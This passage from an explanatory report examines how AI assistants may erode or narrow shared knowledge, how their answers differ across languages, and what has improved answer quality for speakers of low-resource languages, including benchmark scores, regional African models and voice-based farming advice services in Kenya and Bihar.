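Their model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a crop disease spreads, from knowledge of a person's own situation, such as what is wrong with one field. A good decision needs both. A farmer who works out why her maize is turning yellow does so to save her own crop, but she also learns something about the disease that could help her neighbours. If an assistant can diagnose her field from a photograph, she no longer has to do that work, and her neighbours no longer learn anything from her.

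General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If *K* is the community's current general knowledge, *E* is what its members' efforts add and *v* is how much the world changes, then

next period's *K* = 1 / (*v* + 1 / (*K* + *E*))

With invented values of *K* = 10, *E* = 2 and *v* = 1/60, the new *K* is again 10, so effort exactly makes up for change. If AI halves *E* to 1, *K* falls to about 9.3. People then have less general knowledge to help them interpret their own situation, so they gain less from studying it and make even less effort in the next period.

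The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward for a little more effort makes them cut their effort by less than 4%, general knowledge shrinks as AI advice improves but settles at a lower level. If they cut it by more than 4%, general knowledge declines towards zero in any community that starts with too little of it, and in every community once AI advice is accurate enough. In both cases, long-run welfare is highest at some limited level of AI accuracy, so Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately make the advice less precise.

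*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out in its critique of the model that nobody has measured that response to lower rewards. It also calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and commercially unworkable, with some exceptions. Falling activity on Stack Overflow fits the idea that people who get private help share less with others, but it doesn't show whether the response is strong enough to cause a collapse.

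The result rests on three assumptions, and changing any of them would weaken or even reverse it:

- People produce general knowledge only as a by-product of solving their own problems. If they contributed to it separately, as a paid researcher does, better personal advice wouldn't reduce their contributions.
- AI doesn't help communities to pool what their members learn. If it improved pooling quickly enough as its advice got better, it could make up for the lost effort.
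- AI can't discover general knowledge itself. If it can, some knowledge always survives, although better personal advice still reduces the total.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes the last of these as increasingly hard to defend. AI already makes discoveries in fields where a computer can check the results, such as formal mathematics. This ability helps less with recent local facts, because a model can't work them out from first principles and someone in the area has to report them.

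The model also assumes that everyone wants the same things. Robbins objects to this in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, and to the assumption that each generation chooses its effort once and then disappears, without overlapping the next. A few people who keep recording what they know, regardless of what assistants can do, would prevent a total collapse by keeping *E* above zero. Small Wikipedia editions often depend on such people.

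In the model, each community shares knowledge only among its own members, and larger communities can withstand more accurate AI before their shared knowledge collapses. If language communities work this way, small ones would be at risk sooner as AI becomes more accurate. Good translation could protect them by letting their members use what other communities learn, provided those communities study similar problems.

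People can sometimes share more knowledge without all using the same system. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back to the population. Local or specialised systems improve learning in every setting the paper considers. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject, though it may improve learning on others.

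### When each language gets its own account

Assistants could also make populations less alike. Suppose four language groups each have their own account of a war. If an assistant gives all of them one of these accounts, the other three may disappear. If it gives each group its own account, all four survive, but no group hears the other three. A count of distinct claims across all languages would be higher in the second case, even though each person hears only one account in both.

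Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, found that the language of a question changes how often AI models credit some inventors and discoverers but has little effect on others. They asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Models named the Russian physicist Alexander Popov as an inventor of the radio 85% of the time in Russian, but only about half the time in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 percentage points more often when the question was in Chinese. Alexander Graham Bell, Isaac Newton and Guglielmo Marconi appeared in at least 98% of answers whatever the language.

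A Russian speaker therefore usually hears about both Popov and Marconi, while an English speaker may hear only about Marconi. In this case, speakers of the best-resourced language are the ones who miss part of the dispute. However, only 4.6% of answers gave a single name as settled fact, and 60.5% presented the question as fully open.

The language of a prompt also affects models' judgements about current events. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, in 112 languages, to rate their agreement with ten statements that favoured Russia's side in the war in Ukraine and ten that favoured Ukraine's. On a scale from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The models favoured Ukraine in every language,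 but to different degrees.

Countries in whose languages the models gave more pro-Ukrainian answers also gave Ukraine more aid relative to their GDP, and their people tended to view Russia less favourably. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the models' training text, but he didn't trace any propaganda to that text.

Poor model performance in some languages could explain part of the pattern. Sango, spoken in the Central African Republic, had the score closest to zero, at −27. A model that handles Sango poorly might give every statement a middling rating, which would look like weaker support for Ukraine. This is less likely to explain the results in Mandarin or Russian, which models handle well.

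Retrieval can increase these differences, especially because models tend to favour documents in the question's language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports an experiment in which models used state media articles to answer questions about territorial disputes. Answers differed most between languages when the models were given only articles from the country associated with the question's language, and those articles came from outlets aimed at foreigners. Adding local sources can therefore restore a missing viewpoint, but it can also limit people to their own government's view.

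### Several sources, different prompts and earlier media

Critics of the collapse models reply that people don't learn everything from an assistant. Only 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, according to Chupilkin. The browsing study by Gholami and colleagues found that people visited a wider range of websites after they started using AI. People can also recover from bad answers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which easy copying from AI left a population no better off overall until people could learn for themselves whenever a copied answer failed.

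This is a good reply for someone with plenty of sources and quick feedback. It is weaker for someone who can only text an assistant, or who won't discover for years that an account of local history was wrong. Several sources may also repeat the same answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article about them. A reader who checks the chatbot against the article will find they agree, and software that detects AI-written text won't flag the article.

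An assistant can give a wider range of answers if people know what to ask for. Peterson tested this by asking four older models what human well-being depends on according to philosophers. Asking for "diverse" philosophers made little difference. Asking for those from a named region, such as China or the Islamic world, raised a measure of evenness from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that every philosopher or tradition appeared equally often. But a student has to know that Islamic philosophers wrote about well-being before asking for them. Across all the prompts, Aristotle appeared 4,779 times and Avicenna, one of the most influential Islamic philosophers, 83 times.

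Wright and colleagues found that retrieval widens the range of answers without any effort from the user. However, *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that systems with retrieval still make too little use of varied sources for open-ended questions.

Earlier media prompted similar fears. Peterson notes that the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te complained in the twelfth century that, because of books, people had stopped memorising and comparing texts and so repeated errors. After the Second World War, critics worried that a few television channels would make everyone think alike. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that people who rely on Google's top results also read the same pages.

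Books and television didn't destroy knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that it will collapse now. Some knowledge may still have been lost unnoticed, because a story that people stopped telling may have left no record. National broadcasters and textbooks also often made people within a country more alike while leaving countries different from one another, whereas a few companies' assistants now answer questions in most of the world. A country could start a television channel to present its own account, but it can't as easily change the answers its citizens get from a foreign company's assistant.

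## What has raised answer quality for underserved groups

The largest measured gains for speakers of low-resource languages have come with new versions of general-purpose models. Efforts aimed at particular languages, such as regional models and collections of local documents, have had more mixed results.

### Whether the gap is closing anyway

Anthropic publishes Claude's scores by language on translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, and the second from the current edition.

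| Models compared | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 80.1% → 96.6% | 64.7% → 94.0% | 46.1% → 87.0% |
| Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 | 95.8% → 98.5% | 87.1% → 96.9% | 76.4% → 93.6% |
| Opus 4 and Opus 5.5 | 96.7% → 99.2% | 89.5% → 98.3% | 78.9% → 96.3% |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, reaches 98.5% in Yoruba. The gap is still widest in Haiku, the cheapest class of model. The two editions use different versions of the test, which may explain part of the change.

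Results on one unchanged test also show progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the testing report released with the model) gives results in 42 languages. Sonnet 4.5 answered 73.2% of the Yoruba questions correctly and Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.3%, while both got about 93% in English. But accuracy in Igbo fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.7%. Anthropic also mentions research aimed at low-resource languages, so some of the later gains may be deliberate.

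A gap in test scores can shrink because the leading group has no room left to improve. If 5% of the questions have faulty answer keys, even a perfect model would score only 95%. Yoruba speakers clearly got better answers from Sonnet 4.6, but English speakers may also have got better answers to questions harder than any on the test. Anthropic reported that by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages, only 0.4 points more than Fable 5. This test therefore can't measure much further progress.

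The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes scores for several OpenAI models on one human-translated test. Accuracy rose from 83.7% with the small model o3-mini to 90.6% with the stronger o3 in French, and from 63.7% to 78.0% in Yoruba. The gap between the languages shrank from 20 points to under 13 because o3-mini had made more mistakes in Yoruba, which left more to correct. But wrong answers fell by about 40% in both languages, so a question in Yoruba was still more than twice as likely as one in French to get a wrong answer.

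Models have more room to improve on some independent tests. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests how well models analyse the grammar of sentences in nine African languages. After seeing one worked example, GPT-4o linked 46% of words to the correct word in the sentence, GPT-5.2 linked 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro linked 70%. This is progress, but parsing a sentence isn't the same as answering a question, and these figures don't show how much the models' results in English improved. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than in the African languages on average, although some were older models, such as GPT-4.1.

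Answer quality in Indian languages has nearly caught up with English on similar tests. On MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge, Sonnet 4.6 scored on average 2.3 points lower in ten Indian languages than in English. It scored 1.1 points higher in Hindi than in English and 4.7 points lower in Malayalam.

Some of the improvement depends on extra computing. When OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length instead of briefly, its accuracy rose by 12.7 points in Yoruba but only 5.0 in French. A cheap service that turns reasoning off would therefore tend to hurt Yoruba speakers more than French speakers. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was marginally better than o3 in Swahili and Yoruba, while the faster version was marginally worse in all 13 languages tested.

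### New data and regional models

Several large projects are trying to supply the missing data and models. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes grants for work on languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million users, tied to health, farming and justice. The South African start-up Vambo AI has released MORENA, a small open-weight model that it trained from scratch for 12 African languages, English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026).

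Languages with more data usually get better results, but that doesn't prove a new dataset will help, because those languages also tend to have richer speakers and get more attention from developers. A better test compares a model before and after it learns from new text. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) made this comparison possible by continuing the pre-training of open-weight models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on African-language text.

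*AfrIFact* (2026) tested two of the resulting models, AfriqueQwen and AfriqueGemma, on checking health claims. The table shows scores out of 100 when the researchers supplied evidence for each claim.

| Model | Average, ten African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 | 84.1 |
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 77.3 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, general version | 52.1 | 71.3 |
| AfriqueGemma-12B | 37.9 | 47.7 |

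AfriqueQwen nearly matched GPT-5.2 on average and beat it in seven of the ten African languages, which is impressive for a model that an organisation can run on its own computers. Especially poor results in Twi and Wolof pulled down its average. But AfriqueQwen beat GPT-5.2 in English too, so training on African-language text can't fully explain its results. Its gap between English and the African languages was more than twice as large as GPT-5.2's.

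AfriqueGemma did worse than the general version of Gemma, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the African versions, unlike the general one, hadn't been trained to follow instructions. This lack of training may also explain why AfriqueQwen scored only about 34 in every language, including English, in the study's other set-up. A regional model may understand a language well and still need more training before it can work as an assistant.

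In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), models adapted to African languages also did worse than the originals, this time at teaching those languages to English speakers. The researchers suspect that the models had learned from unsuitable material, such as code and mathematics, and that the task relied too much on English. Adapting a model to a language can therefore make it less useful to some people learning it.

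Training one model on many languages doesn't guarantee equal quality either, since the multilingual Aya and Apertus models still did better in English.

Koyejo told Stanford HAI that nobody yet knows whether large, regional or single-language models are best. Larger models have the advantage that what they learn from one language can improve their answers in a related one, as with Spanish and Portuguese. One model is also easier for a company to maintain than hundreds. But for a language close to extinction, he thinks a separate model may be more productive.

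### Local documents and spoken questions

An organisation can give an AI assistant trusted local documents to improve its answers without training a model. It can also let people ask questions aloud, which helps those who can't read. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that did both.

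Suppose a farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones to ask in Swahili when to plant beans. The service handles the call as follows:

1. Speech recognition turns the question into Swahili text.
2. Translation software puts it into English.
3. The system fetches a weather forecast and searches for Kenyan planting advice.
4. A language model writes an answer from them.
5. Software translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud.

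The farmer hears the reply five to eight seconds later. A mistake at any step can spoil the answer. For example, if the speech recogniser gets the crop's name wrong, the search may return good advice for a different crop.

In a survey of over 800 farmers, the services had an average net promoter score of 60. This is the percentage who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who probably wouldn't. Other digital farming services score 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men. Without these services, farmers would often get no advice, since Kenya has fewer than one government farming adviser for every 1,000 farmers.

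Satisfaction doesn't show that the advice was right or that harvests improved, and the partners were still preparing studies of yields and incomes. About 30% of those surveyed had a degree or other higher qualification, so the sample wasn't typical of farmers. A third of respondents found the information hard to understand, more often those with less schooling. Of those who hadn't acted on the advice, half lacked money or supplies such as seed.

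Finding the right document is harder when people word their questions naturally. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested search methods on farming documents, including some in Bengali. A common method that matches texts by meaning placed the right document in the top ten for 97% of formally worded safety questions but only 9% of questions in farmers' everyday language. Keyword matching worked better when the question and document were both in Bengali, while matching by meaning worked better when their languages differed, so a service may need both.

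One remedy is to train the search system on the way people talk. For *KinyaColBERT* (2025), paid annotators in Rwanda recorded casual questions about official farming documents, sometimes with greetings and introductions, as callers would. Someone also has to keep the documents current. The collection in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* goes back to 1999, and a search that finds an old pesticide recommendation still counts as correct. Collis and colleagues found that getting access to documents, checking them and maintaining them took a lot of labour.

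Supplying evidence can make answers worse. In *AfrIFact*, GPT-5.2 scored about 3 to 4 points lower in African languages with evidence than without it, and its English scores also fell. The model may already have learned many of the facts in training, and the passages may have led it to wrong answers. Retrieval is more likely to help with facts that models haven't learned, as it did with the Cantonese and Bavarian questions.

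Whitehead (2026) reports that voice services in South Africa have trouble with local accents, delays and languages (*South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages*). Collis and colleagues reduced delays by hosting software in the country and sending less audio, but couldn't keep them consistently short.

### Better Japanese and the rise in users

Microsoft attributes part of the rise in AI use in Japan to better answers, as it did for South Korea. The share of working-age people in Japan using AI rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft says this was more than three times faster than the global average, but the global share rose by 1.5 points, so Japan's increase was about 2.3 times as large.

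Models improved in Japanese across successive generations, with accuracy on Japanese professional exams rising from about 51% to over 90%. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, while GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. Japanese scores rose by 30 points and English scores by 19, so nearly two thirds of the Japanese gain was matched in English. Users may therefore have been responding to models that had improved overall.

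The timing also doesn't fit this explanation well. GPT-4o had greatly reduced the gap between English and Japanese by August 2024, well before the rise in early 2026. On a harder version of the test, the gap fell from 6 points with GPT-4o to 2 with GPT-5 in August 2025. (Japanese is ahead for GPT-5 in Microsoft's text, but English seems to be ahead in its chart.) People may take months to notice that a product has improved, but that delay makes it hard to tell which change attracted them.

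Ireland's share rose by 3.8 points in the same quarter and Britain's by 3.3, although neither country needed AI to improve in Japanese or any other new language. But both started from much higher levels, and Japan's use had grown by 34% since the first half of 2025, compared with 18% worldwide, so Japan's faster growth still needs explaining. Microsoft also cites national policies and a wider choice of AI products, and its chart marks when image generation arrived.

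A stronger test would compare use in many languages before and after the release of one model. New features such as image generation usually arrive in every language at once, so if use rose most in the languages where answers improved most, better language skills would be a more convincing cause.

### Who pays and who controls the data

Companies have less reason to improve answers in a language whose speakers can't pay much. Suppose 40 million people speak a language, 10% of them use an assistant, and 2% of those users pay $5 a month. The company would earn $4.8 million a year. If another language has 6 million speakers, 40% of them use the assistant, and 10% of those users pay $20 a month, the company would earn $57.6 million a year, 12 times as much from far fewer speakers.

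An open dataset also helps every company that trains on it, so each has a reason to let someone else pay for it. This is the usual argument for public or charitable funding. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommends funding research in languages other than English and giving more computing power to researchers who lack it.

Mobile operators may have a commercial reason to contribute, because people are more likely to buy data if they can use the internet in their own language. Their association, GSMA, has joined the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo in an initiative to build shared African models, according to *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026).

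Communities that supply data may not benefit from it, and Koyejo describes a long history of outsiders collecting data this way. Some communities now use licences that let developers train models while contributors keep their rights, and others build their own models. *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) argues that communities should be paid and lead the work.

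Control over data can hurt speakers if it keeps text out of the assistants that most of them use. A community could reduce that harm by charging large companies while letting local schools and start-ups use the data free. It would still have to decide who can sign agreements on its behalf, which is much harder for a language with millions of speakers in several countries than for a village that owns recordings of its own elders.

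### Publishing results by language

Olofsson also proposes that developers publish accuracy and safety results for every language they claim to support, and that governments refuse to buy systems that don't work in the languages people use. She writes that the EU's AI Act requires such reporting only in limited consumer-facing cases.

Averages are a poor substitute for separate scores in each language because they can hide a very low one. If a model scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in one, its average would still be 94.0%. Anthropic listed low-resource languages individually in the Sonnet 4.6 system card but gave only averages for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's current table by language includes Yoruba and Swahili but leaves out Igbo and Chichewa, in which Sonnet 4.6 did worst.

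Reporting could lead a developer to stop claiming to support a language instead of improving its model's answers in that language, or to train specifically for the published test. Translated exams would miss many of the local facts that models lack, so useful reporting would need questions written by local people. Olofsson would also withhold approval for high-stakes uses, such as civic information, from models that miss a minimum standard. That would protect people who have a better source, but it could leave others with a worse one.

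### Electricity, connections and schooling first

Some of the money for improving AI models might do more good if it were spent on electricity and schools. Microsoft reports that 88.9% of people in the Global South have electricity and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 98.1% and 70.1% in the Global North. A better Hausa model doesn't help someone who can't charge a phone, while electricity and schools also benefit people who never use AI.

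In the simple model of who gains, the assistant adds about 3.4 right answers per hundred questions for the invented poor group. Raising its accuracy from 75% to 85% would increase that gain to 4.3, while raising use from 16% to 24% would increase it to 5.0. Doing both would increase it to 6.5, a larger rise than the two separate rises combined, because the better answers would reach more people.

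The reply is that the choice between internet connections and recordings should depend on cost as well as benefit. Connecting a rural region can require towers, power lines and years of subsidies, while a set of recordings can improve many services for everyone who speaks the language. Connections also do little for people's knowledge if they find nothing useful online.

The best choice therefore depends on what is holding people back in each place. A town with good internet coverage but poor answers in its language could gain most from better data in that language. Neither a better model nor a faster connection would have been enough for the farmers who understood the advice but couldn't afford seed.
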